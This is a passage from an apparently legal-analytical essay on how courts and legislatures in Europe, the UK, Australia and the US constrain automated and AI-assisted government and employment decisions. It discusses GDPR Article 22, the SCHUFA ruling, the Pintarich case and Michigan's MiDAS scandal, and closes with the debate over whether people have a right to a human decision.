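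Calo and Citron's objection about lost expertise still applies if the agency cannot explain its own system. The claim about precision also has a problem, because a goal such as "minimise wrong payments" leaves open how many families may wrongly lose their money to prevent one overpayment. Somebody has to set that number, and it may be a contractor's engineer. The argument also fits today's AI agents less well, because officials typically instruct them in ordinary language. An agent clearing a backlog of income reviews may therefore have no mathematical goal that anyone in the agency chose. Coglianese and Lehr are probably right that American courts would accept a well-specified prediction model with an accountable official above it, but their reasoning gives much less support to an agent with loose instructions.

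### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included Diella, an AI system he called a minister. He said it would make public procurement free of corruption. Under Albania's constitution, only someone eligible for election to parliament can become a minister, so a minister must be an adult citizen. Opposition politicians called the move unconstitutional.

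The president's decree avoided the problem by making Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", rather than appointing Diella. Diella therefore holds no office, and whatever it does is legally the act of the prime minister or of the officials who adopt its output. Rama's announcement exaggerated the machine's role.

A company that loses a tender would do better to challenge how the award was made than to dispute Diella's title. Under the French test, it would ask whether the award rested solely on the software and whether anyone could explain in detail how the software had ranked the bids. The reasoning in the SyRI case suggests asking for the criteria and treating a refusal as a reason to doubt the whole process. An American court would look for the officer who made the award. Rama is formally accountable for Diella, but a prime minister cannot examine every tender,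 so a bidder needs the name of an official who examined the one it lost.

### Bans, statutes and checks

Constitutional principles restrict automation in three main ways, and governments can respond differently to each.

| Effect of the principle | Examples | How a government can comply |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids a kind of automation | France: no sole reliance on algorithms that revise their own rules unchecked. EU: no such systems in passenger screening. United States: no final decisions by software, if courts accepted the Appointments Clause argument | Have people validate changes to the system, or have an official take the decision |
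| Demands legislation first | Germany: parliament must decide whether to allow voting machines. United States: Congress must supply a principle, and speak clearly on major questions | Pass a statute that sets the main conditions |
| Demands verifiability | Germany: votes that citizens can check. Netherlands: insight into the risk model, or safeguards that make up for its absence. France: a detailed explanation to the person concerned | Keep a paper record, publish criteria, arrange independent review |

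The South African ruling does not fit the table, because a government could pass a statute, publish the criteria and still refuse the grant to people entitled to it.

The outright bans are few and narrow, and no court in these cases declared a general right to be governed by human beings. One reason is that claimants challenge a particular system, and judges usually stop at the first ground sufficient to decide the case. The Hague District Court, for example, found a breach of the right to private life and left the claims about data protection law and fair trial undecided. Judges also allow elected legislatures some latitude in how they organise the state, which seems to include choosing between clerks and computers unless the choice affects somebody's rights.

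A general right would also be difficult to define. It would have to distinguish the risk score from the benefits calculator, which few people would want to abolish, and say how much a person must do before a decision counts as human. The right would offer little protection if a signature were enough, but if officials had to study every file closely, much ordinary administration would violate the right, including some that never involved a computer.

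The narrow approach puts the people affected at a disadvantage, because a government that loses can redesign the system and try again, and someone then has to bring a new case. SyRI's legal basis took effect in January 2014, the claimants sued in March 2018, and they won in February 2020.

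## What must an official do before relying on a machine?

A claimant who loses her rent assistance rarely needs a constitutional argument to challenge the decision, because administrative law limits who may make it and how. Courts developed most of these limits for human officials, long before agencies used software. The person with legal authority must make the decision, find out enough to make it sensibly, give reasons where the law requires them, and stay open to treating an unusual case differently. An agency that makes general rules must also be able to justify them. If an agency breaches any of these duties, a court can usually set its decision aside, although the agency may then lawfully make the same decision again.

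### The authorised person must decide

Statutes usually give powers to a minister, but in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943) the English Court of Appeal treated a civil servant's decision as the minister's own. The civil servant had requisitioned a food company's factory in wartime, and the company objected that the minister had never considered the matter. The judges reasoned that no minister could personally make thousands of decisions, and that the minister answered to Parliament for what officials did and for choosing officials senior enough to do it.

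*Around the Black Box* (Casale, 2021) proposes using the *Carltona* principle to challenge machine-learning decisions that agencies take without "an accountable and identifiable human being", because software is not an official and cannot be questioned in Parliament. The argument is strongest when no official takes part in the decision, since otherwise the department can name the official who signed it as the accountable person. Parliament can also override the principle. The Social Security Act 1998, for example, lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation.

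In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), judges of the Federal Court of Australia disagreed about whether a decision needs any human thought. Joseph Pintarich owed about $1.16 million, including some $335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to waive the interest. An official agreed that he could pay the tax itself first while the office considered his request. The official then keyed some details into a template and sent the letter without reading it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of $839,115.43, including interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed the money from his bank and paid on time. The office later refused to waive most of the interest.

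All three judges thought the letter naturally meant that this payment would settle the whole debt. Two of them nevertheless held that the office had made no decision about the interest because, in their view, a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it outwardly. The official had thought about when Pintarich should pay but had reached no conclusion on the interest, so the office could still decide later. The High Court refused permission for a further appeal in October 2018, as Campbell (2018) reported in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*.

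Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. The majority had taken its two-part test from a case about when a refugee tribunal's decision became final, where nobody doubted that the tribunal member had thought about the decision. Kerr argued that people can make decisions they did not intend, as judges do when an order contains a slip, and that automated systems were making the expectation of human thought an "artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the official acted within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Otherwise an agency could disown its letter by pointing to what its official was thinking. The majority expected such cases to be rare, but Kerr doubted it.

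The majority's rule prevents a badly chosen template from giving away public money. But the tax office could have argued that the letter was a mistaken and invalid decision, and it chose not to. Kerr's test is fairer to citizens, who can see a letter but not the thoughts behind it. Requiring human thought can help the agency, as it did here, because Pintarich needed the decision to exist. In other cases it might help the citizen. A woman whose payments were stopped by software, for example, might welcome a finding that nobody decided to stop them.

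### Laws that permit automated decisions

A legislature can avoid this uncertainty by stating when a machine's output counts as a decision. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an agency to issue a fully automated decision only if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. A fixed fee that depends only on a vehicle's weight could qualify, but a finding that someone has "special hardship" generally could not. A companion provision requires agencies that use automated systems to consider relevant facts that the software would miss. Separate rules for tax and social security require an official to handle a case if its circumstances call for it.

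The German provision doesn't restrict software that only recommends a result. It therefore leaves open how much an official must do before accepting a recommendation, which is the harder problem in most offices.

Australia has permitted automation one statute at a time. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises federal agencies that want new legislation but is not itself law, states that a system needs express legal authority to make a decision. It also states that the statute must name, by position, the person with ultimate responsibility. Statutes typically treat the system's decision as that person's own, which gives a claimant someone to challenge. But that person is usually a minister or the head of a department, who will never have seen the claimant's file.

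The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended in 2023 that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and the government accepted the recommendation. That framework does not yet exist. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public in 2024 and early 2025, and in July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing the framework, as iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

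On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would generally bar agencies from automating discretionary judgements. It would also require risk assessments, human override of high-risk decisions and a right to quick review. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a parliamentary tracker, lists that day's second reading as the latest stage. Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards.

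Chaney's main example is the software that sets home-support packages for older people. She told parliament that for most of a year, staff could not override a result even when they believed it was wrong. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* quotes her complaint that a late fix covers only "clearly incorrect" cases. One narrower reform does have a start date, 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by federal privacy law must from then on explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, this may apply even where a person makes the final decision.

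### Finding out whether the machine is reliable

An official who does decide must first make reasonable inquiries. English courts trace this duty to a dispute in the 1970s about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council dropped a plan to replace its selective grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out the plan. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had not established whether the council could select pupils without the teachers' help, and he lost the case.

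Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the *Tameside* duty extends to AI. If a recommendation materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The extent of the inquiry would depend on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the system. This would help people who fall outside the UK's safeguards for solely automated decisions because an official took part.

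Courts enforce the duty lightly. The choice of what inquiries to make is mainly the authority's, and a judge will not intervene just because more would have been sensible. Under the *Wednesbury* standard, named after a 1947 case, the claimant must show that no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this is adequate and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because when an authority relies heavily on a system, information about the system's reliability may become central to a rational decision.

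Suppose a council tests a tool on 1,000 ordinary files but never on applicants with several health problems. A court applying *Wednesbury* might well find that a reasonable council could consider this enough testing. Under Craig's approach, the council would probably have to explain why it left out the people most likely to suffer from an error. Craig's approach therefore gives claimants more protection, but Huq's is easier for a judge to adopt because it does not change the threshold.

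An English appeal court has required similar inquiries under a different law. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the police had used live facial recognition without checking for themselves whether it made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The judges held that the police had breached their statutory duty to consider equality, and that the supplier's commercial secrecy about details of the training data did not excuse them. The law firm Browne Jacobson warns in *AI in local decision making* that under *Tameside* too, an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain where its inputs came from or how good they are.

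British asylum decisions could test Huq's argument. The Home Office uses one generative AI tool to summarise asylum cases and another to search country information. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group, found that experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July 2026. A small sample can be enough if it is random and someone acts on the results. The finding that errors were more common in the sample than in the pilot is more damaging. If the department knew this and carried on without asking why, it would find it hard to show that its inquiries were reasonable.

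### Reasons and exceptions

English law has no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes require them, and they are often the only way a claimant can see how an official decided. Generative AI makes this duty easier to satisfy on paper. Software can predict a result from similar past cases, then write a plausible explanation for an overworked official to approve. Australian Public Law's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses this prospect and the idea that officials can't delegate their duty to think. Sinclair (2025), in *Struggling to Combat the Code*, asks whether an agency could satisfy the duty to give reasons by disclosing a model's source code and training data. That would be useless to most claimants because they still couldn't see which fact in their own file mattered.

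Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, set stricter terms in April 2019 (judgment 2270). After a 2015 school reform, the education ministry had used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts. Some teachers had to move to distant provinces while lower-ranked colleagues got the places they wanted, and nobody could tell them why. The court treated the algorithm as an administrative rule in mathematical form. The ministry therefore had to be able to explain who had designed it, what priorities it applied and what data it used, in terms that citizens and judges could understand.

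In December 2019 (judgment 8472), the Council of State set out three principles. People must be able to find out whether an automated process affects them and to understand its logic. The algorithm must not be the only basis for a decision, so a person must be able to check, confirm or reject the result. The algorithm must not discriminate. The judges added that companies that supply software for public decisions accept the transparency those decisions require, so they can't rely on trade secrecy.

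Italy's December ruling allowed agencies to use algorithms for discretionary decisions as well as mechanical ones. German law bars fully automated decisions in discretionary matters. The Italian approach is more flexible, but its protection depends on whether the person checking the result has the time and knowledge to reject it.

A public body with discretion may adopt a policy for ordinary cases, but English courts require it to listen to anyone with something new to say. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel warns Australian agencies that software can breach this principle by inflexibly applying preset criteria to decisions that need individual attention. An official who refuses everyone below a certain score breaks the same rule, even if they personally sign every refusal.

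American courts ask whether an agency's action was "arbitrary and capricious". Under the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in *State Farm*, the agency must examine the relevant data and explain a rational connection between the facts and its choice. The Center for Progressive Reform's *AI as ‘Arbitrary’ Intelligence* argues that black-box AI may prevent judges from applying this test, because a model's explanation may not match what produced its output. Courts already face a similar problem with pretext, where officials state one reason and act on another.

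Officials can reasonably rely on a model they can't explain when it predicts something the agency can later check, such as whether a claimant's employer will confirm her income. A common argument for this is that courts accept instruments which officials can't explain. An inspector who fines a food company for storing meat too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate but need not understand how it works. The argument is weak for a language model that recommends whether a rule's benefits justify its costs, because the agency has no known right answers to test it against.

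### When AI helps to write the rules

The United States government has begun to use AI to decide which rules to keep and to draft new ones. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House cost-cutting team, had built a tool to identify federal regulations for repeal. The housing department had used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks, and an employee there said it had misread the law in places. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the transportation department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel told staff that a rule did not need to be perfect, only "good enough."

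American law does not forbid agencies from drafting rules with AI. A court normally waits for the final rule, then reviews the agency's published explanation and the record behind it. Internal drafts usually stay out of that record, so a challenger may never learn that software wrote the text. The easiest rules to challenge would be those with visible mistakes in their justification, such as a citation to a study that does not exist. A well-written explanation that no official had seriously considered would be much harder to attack, because American courts are reluctant to question officials about their thinking.

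Sorting public comments with AI raises a different risk, though agencies have good reason to want help. When the federal communications regulator proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Language models make comments on this scale cheaper to produce. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that these models have already drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.

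An agency must respond to significant comments, and a comment's significance doesn't depend on how many people make the same point. Suppose software sorts 50,000 comments on a benefits rule into 30 groups and an official reads a summary of each group. Only one commenter, a payroll clerk, points out that the proposed income formula counts some wages twice. If the software files the clerk's comment under "opposes benefit cuts", the agency may never answer it. A court could then set the rule aside, and the agency could not use the software's mistake as an excuse. To reduce this risk, the agency could have people read a random sample from each group and every comment the software had trouble sorting.

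Sinclair also raises the possibility that an authority could meet a duty to consult by simulating public opinion with AI. American rulemaking law leaves little room for this, because it entitles interested people to take part. A simulation might predict how payroll clerks would vote, but it is unlikely to reveal the double counting that one of them noticed at work.

### One housing application

This case is invented, but the legal rules are those of England. Daniel is 43, homeless and depressed. He drinks heavily, has slept rough for long periods and has no family to turn to. The council will owe him much more help if he is "vulnerable" in the legal sense. *Vulnerable people*, guidance from the housing charity Shelter, explains that several problems together can make someone vulnerable even if none would alone, and that a lack of family or friends can count towards this.

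A language model summarises Daniel's file. A second tool gives him a vulnerability score of 0.31, below the council's guideline of 0.40, and the language model drafts a refusal. A housing officer signs it. Daniel can ask for an internal review, in which another officer must reconsider the case independently. If that fails, he can appeal to the county court on a point of law.

| Duty | What Daniel can show from his own papers | What he would need from the council |
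|---|---|---|
| The authorised person decides | An officer's name is on the letter | Logs showing whether the officer opened the file, and for how long |
| The officer inquires | He gave the council his doctor's details, and the doctor never heard from it | The AI summary, and tests of both tools on cases like his |
| Reasons and open discretion | The letter discusses each problem separately and never considers them together | Figures on how often officers depart from the score |
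| The general rule is reasoned | The council consulted residents before adopting the 0.40 guideline | The responses, and how software sorted them |

The claimant's argument that nobody made the decision is weak. Councils may delegate these decisions to officers, and a court will ordinarily assume that the officer who signed the letter made the decision. *Pintarich* doesn't bind English judges. Even a log showing that the officer had the file open for only 40 seconds would mainly support a complaint that the officer made inadequate inquiries.

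The council's failure to contact his doctor gives Daniel a stronger argument, since housing law specifically requires the council to make inquiries. Under *Wednesbury*, he would have to show that no reasonable council could have decided without the doctor's evidence. If Huq is right, Daniel could also argue that the council should have tested whether the scoring tool handles combined problems, but only if he knows about the tool.

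Daniel's strongest argument is that the officer had to consider his problems together and, as the letter shows, did not. This argument doesn't depend on AI, and a judge can find the error by reading one page. It is harder to prove from a single refusal that the council applied the guideline too rigidly, because Daniel would need to know what happened to other people who scored below 0.40. To challenge the guideline itself, he would have to show that the council had ignored an important response to its consultation. English councils have no general duty to consult the public before adopting a policy, but a council that does consult must consider the responses conscientiously.

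A better language model could remove Daniel's strongest argument without improving the decision. If it added a fluent paragraph about the combined effect of his problems, and the officer approved the letter without thinking about them, the letter would still appear lawful. An article in Local Government Lawyer warns that, without a duty to disclose, applicants may struggle to tell whether AI influenced their case. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, likewise found that people are often unaware that AI affects them. A general notice like the one Australia is about to require would alert Daniel that AI may have been used, but would not tell him what happened to his file.

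Daniel can ask for a copy of his personal data, which should include the summary and the score if the council kept them. He could then compare the summary with his file and might find that the model left out the years he slept rough. If the council overwrote the summary when it closed the case, he cannot make that comparison, and a court cannot order the council to produce a record that no longer exists. A judge may draw an inference against a council that can't explain why the record is missing, but doesn't have to. Without that inference, Daniel's case about the council's inquiries again depends on why nobody phoned his doctor, which is still unexplained.

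## When can a person demand a human decision?

Administrative law would let Daniel challenge how the council reached its refusal, but not insist that a person decide his case. European data protection law comes closest to giving him that right. The UK replaced its version with a weaker one in February 2026, and California has passed a narrow version for employees. The US Constitution instead requires the government to give notice and a fair hearing before it takes away something a person is entitled to.

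### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition that applies even if no one objects, although the wording suggests that a person must object first.

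There must be a decision, and the court reads that term broadly enough to include calculating a score. The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect. Stopping a benefit or cancelling a contract has a legal effect, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

Most disputes are about the word "solely" in Article 22. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) states that the article covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so a token approval does not exempt a decision. Four Uber drivers relied on this rule after the company closed their accounts because its software suspected fraud. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for three of them. Uber had not heard the drivers, and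 it could not show that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result. Uber had to prove that human involvement was meaningful, which the drivers could hardly have disproved from outside the company.

Article 22's three exceptions allow an organisation to take a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law instead, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Decisions about welfare claimants will usually fall under this legal exception, so a claimant's protection depends largely on the safeguards her national parliament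 wrote into the law.

The article doesn't specify what the human reviewer must do. In 2018, the EU's data protection regulators adopted guidelines that partly fill this gap. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and ability to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person has added. The guidelines influence regulators and courts but do not bind them.

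### When a score counts as the decision

Many automated decisions involve two organisations. In Germany, the company SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and lenders use the scores to decide on loans. After a lender refused a woman known in the case as OQ, she asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it had decided nothing, because the lender had refused the loan.

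The Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023 (C-634/21). It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score, and the German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender could not have explained the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

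The judges did not say how much a decision-maker must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision. If a benefits agency buys risk scores from a contractor and stops payments in 98% of the cases above a threshold, the score almost certainly counts. At 60%, that is arguable. A claimant would need the agency's figures to make the argument, because she sees only her own case. The ruling did not ban credit scoring, which a contract, consent or a statute can still justify.

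A person can't easily contest a decision without knowing the reason for it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a customer was refused a mobile phone contract of €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would satisfy this duty. It could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if she had moved house less often. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to a regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

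An explanation of that kind would help a customer whose data are wrong, but it would be less useful to one whose data are correct and who thinks a phone company shouldn't count her old addresses against her.

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to two of them. The first would have allowed the automated decisions Article 22 covers under certain conditions, instead of prohibiting them with exceptions. The second would have let an organisation call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

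Changing the prohibition to a permission could matter in court even if the three exceptions stayed the same, because EU judges generally read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. The change to the contract exception would have a more direct effect, because an organisation may currently struggle to show that automation is necessary if an employee could do the job equally well.

National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, at first rejected both changes. Their compromise draft of February 2026 left Article 22 alone, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*. In April the Council's presidency brought part of the proposal back. Its explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (Council of the EU, 2026), describes a text that keeps the prohibition but clarifies the contract exception in a recital, a paragraph of the preamble that helps courts interpret a law.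 A recital in the draft of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2026), says that a decision can be automated even if a human could also make it.

A minority of governments, led by Germany and Poland, blocked the June draft, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026). Governments agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February, after which it can start negotiating with the governments. White's summary of the October agreement, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers personal data, AI training and cookies but not Article 22, so the June recital is only an indication of what governments now want. Until Parliament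 and the governments agree on a new law, Article 22 applies unchanged.

Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec of the European Trade Union Institute tested the Commission's proposal on past cases. According to Turki, they concluded that Uber would have had a stronger case against the drivers, because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with them. No court has tested this argument. The drivers would still have had the right to human intervention afterwards, but a driver can't earn money through a closed account while waiting for that intervention.

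### The UK's Article 22C

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and then rewrote Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, UK organisations have been able to fully automate most of their significant decisions without meeting one of the three exceptions. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, including many disability benefit decisions, because they use health records.

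In return, under Article 22C, the organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards closely resemble the EU's. The main difference is that a British company no longer has to justify leaving people out of the original decision. The change matters less for government agencies, because Parliament could already pass a statute authorising them to automate decisions.

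A neighbouring provision, Article 22A, defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision resulted from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. This could help a claimant whose caseworker merely adopted a risk score. However, ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, so a government could loosen the test without a new act of Parliament.

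Article 22C itself sets few requirements for the person who intervenes. It does not require the reviewer to have had no part in the original process, to look afresh at the whole file or to give written reasons. A company could plausibly claim to comply by having an employee read the complaint, look at the same screen and confirm the result. The customer would have to argue that this was not real intervention.

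### California's rule for dismissals

California has set out the reviewer's job in more detail, though only for employment. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. According to SmarterArticles' blog analysis *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), from 1 July 2027 employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must first corroborate its output with other information, such as personnel records, work samples or witness interviews. The employer may not use output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

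The law's main advance on Article 22 is that it covers decisions in which the employer relied "primarily" on software, so the duty still applies when a manager approves the software's recommendation. The employer must then give the worker written notice that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output. The worker can ask for a description of the data the system used.

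Enforcement is weaker, because workers cannot sue under the law and depend on the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor to act. The maximum penalty is $500 per violation, so an employer that unlawfully dismissed 300 people would face at most $150,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation. A large company might find that cheaper than 300 careful reviews. Workers also learn about the system only after the employer has used it against them. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill that required advance notice, complaining that it would burden businesses that used even harmless tools.

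### Due process and the *Mathews* test

The US Constitution bars federal and state governments from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Property includes benefits that the law entitles a person to and public jobs that the employer can end only for good cause. The rule does not bind private companies, so an Uber driver or a warehouse worker cannot rely on it.

Courts decide how much procedure the government owes a person by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a man's disability benefits before holding a hearing. A court weighs the importance of what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake under existing procedures together with the likely value of better ones, and the burden the better ones would place on the government.

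Suppose a state replaces nurses' judgement with an algorithm. The algorithm cuts home care by 20 hours a week for each of 2,000 disabled people, and 200 of the cuts are mistakes. The letter to each person gives only their new total hours.

The private interest is strong because someone who needs help to eat or get out of bed cannot wait months for an appeal. The risk of error is 10%, and nobody can spot a mistake from the letter. Listing the answers the algorithm used and showing which had changed would cost very little, and it would let a woman wrongly recorded as able to walk unaided see the error at once.

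Sending a nurse to review every case before the cut would cost far more. At $300 a visit, the reviews would cost $600,000. If they took four weeks and care cost $20 an hour, the state would also spend $2.88 million on care for the 1,800 people whose cuts were correct. The state could instead send the better letter and review only the cases of people who object. If 400 people did, including 150 of those with mistakes, the reviews would cost $120,000 and the extra care for the other 250 would cost $400,000.

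A court would probably require the better letter and a review on request. Reviewing everyone would cost an additional $2.96 million and would protect only 50 more people, even if the nurses caught every mistake. Those 50 may include the people least able to write to the agency, which is a serious weakness of any system that relies on people to object. Judges rarely have figures this clear, because the two sides often dispute the error rate.

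Under this test, the nurse's review counts only for the mistakes it would prevent, so due process would not require it if a second program caught the same mistakes more cheaply.

### What American claimants have won

Idaho's Medicaid agency, which provides public health insurance for people on low incomes, used a formula to set care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. When budgets fell, the agency at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. In 2015 an appeal court in *K.W. v. Armstrong* upheld an order that barred the agency from cutting budgets without properly explaining why. The claimants' lawyers then examined the formula and found that the state had collected records to build it but thrown out about two-thirds of them because of errors and gaps. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula produced arbitrary results and violated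 due process.

In the Arkansas home-care case, officials admitted that they did not understand their own software, which had reduced the claimants' hours by an average of 43%. Some claimants described going without food or lying in soiled clothes. But the state's supreme court upheld a temporary ban for a different reason in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), finding that the agency had probably failed to give the public proper notice of the new method before adopting it. The claimants did not have to show that the algorithm was unfair, although it later emerged that the software had handled diabetes and cerebral palsy incorrectly. The claimants gained time and publicity, but an agency that loses on this ground can hold a proper consultation and adopt a similar algorithm.

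Houston's public school teachers challenged scores that estimated how much each of them had improved pupils' test results. The school district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers rated ineffective on these scores. The company that calculated the scores kept its code secret, and the district did not check them. Correcting one teacher's score would have meant rerunning the whole analysis, which could change other teachers' scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed the due process claim to go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to verify their scores. He dismissed a separate claim that the scores were too irrational to use. The ruling therefore does not rule out an imprecise formula, provided the people it affects can check how the district applied it to them. The district then settled, agreeing not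 to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

Michigan's unemployment agency caused the greatest harm of the four. Between 2013 and 2015 it used its MiDAS software to accuse about 40,000 people of fraud, often because they and an employer had reported different earnings. The agency sent questions to online accounts that many of them no longer checked, then treated a failure to reply as an admission of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, plus interest. When the software acted alone, it made about 21,000 false accusations, an error rate of 93%.

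The agency refunded about $21 million, but the refunds did not compensate people who had gone bankrupt or lost their homes. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that victims could claim damages from the state for violating the due process clause of the state constitution. Without that ruling, the agency could have taken people's wages for years and owed them little more than a refund. The state then settled for $20 million.

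### Is a human decision worth having?

A common argument for human decisions is that dignity requires them: someone who loses a job or a home should be able to face a person who understands what the loss means. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the union federation that sponsored SB 947, said that "bosses should have souls", according to SmarterArticles. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offered a more precise version in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should also be subject to judgement, as a juror may one day be a defendant. Software could not meet this requirement, however accurate it became.

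Supporters also value contestability and mercy. A claimant can tell an official something that no form covers, and the official can ask questions. An official can also see that a rule, correctly applied, would ruin a family, and look for a lawful way to avoid that.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejected such arguments in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Cary Coglianese, who defended automated government in *Regulating by Robot*, endorses that conclusion in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. They argue that people should have a right to a well-made decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. Human reasoning is often as opaque as software, and police officers who stop people in the street usually give no written reasons. Machine errors and biases may be easier to find and correct than human ones. Huq would rather improve flawed software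 than add a "reliably unreliable" human check.

Huq also denies that human decisions are more dignified. A claimant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger, who may dislike her, examine her failings. Coglianese adds that many people already prefer automated services, such as eBay's system for settling disputes between buyers and sellers. That example is weak, because a welfare claimant can't switch to another agency the way a dissatisfied eBay customer can shop elsewhere. His point about delay is stronger, since someone might reasonably prefer an accurate answer from a machine today to a two-year wait for an overworked official.

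Experience with public agencies supports much of this scepticism. Human officials in the Netherlands reclaimed whole years of childcare allowance and showed the parents little mercy, and Michigan's staff let through many false accusations of fraud. AI has weakened the argument from contestability since Huq wrote, because language models can now respond to an objection with a relevant question. The argument about role reversal does not depend on how well software performs, but it applies more naturally to a criminal trial than to a phone contract. According to The Regulatory Review, Huq concedes that machines may do worse than people at fundamental choices about values.

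A right to a well-made decision is hard to enforce. A single claimant cannot measure a system's error rate, and in Michigan the figures came out only after the agency had accused tens of thousands of people. But she can ask for a person to review her file, and she can tell whether anyone answered. A legislature that accepts Huq's argument should therefore require agencies to test their systems and publish the error rates, and should keep human review on request at least until they do. Huq would probably object to the cost of that review if the tests showed that it made decisions worse, and his objection would be reasonable.

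### When a person signs what a machine has shaped

All these rules protect a person less when a human formally makes a decision that software has largely determined. Ben Wagner, whose work the blog SmarterArticles discusses, calls this arrangement quasi-automation. The blog illustrates it with an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore, where the company dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in just over a year. Amazon's lawyer wrote that the company's system generated warnings and dismissals automatically. Amazon told critics that supervisors could override it.

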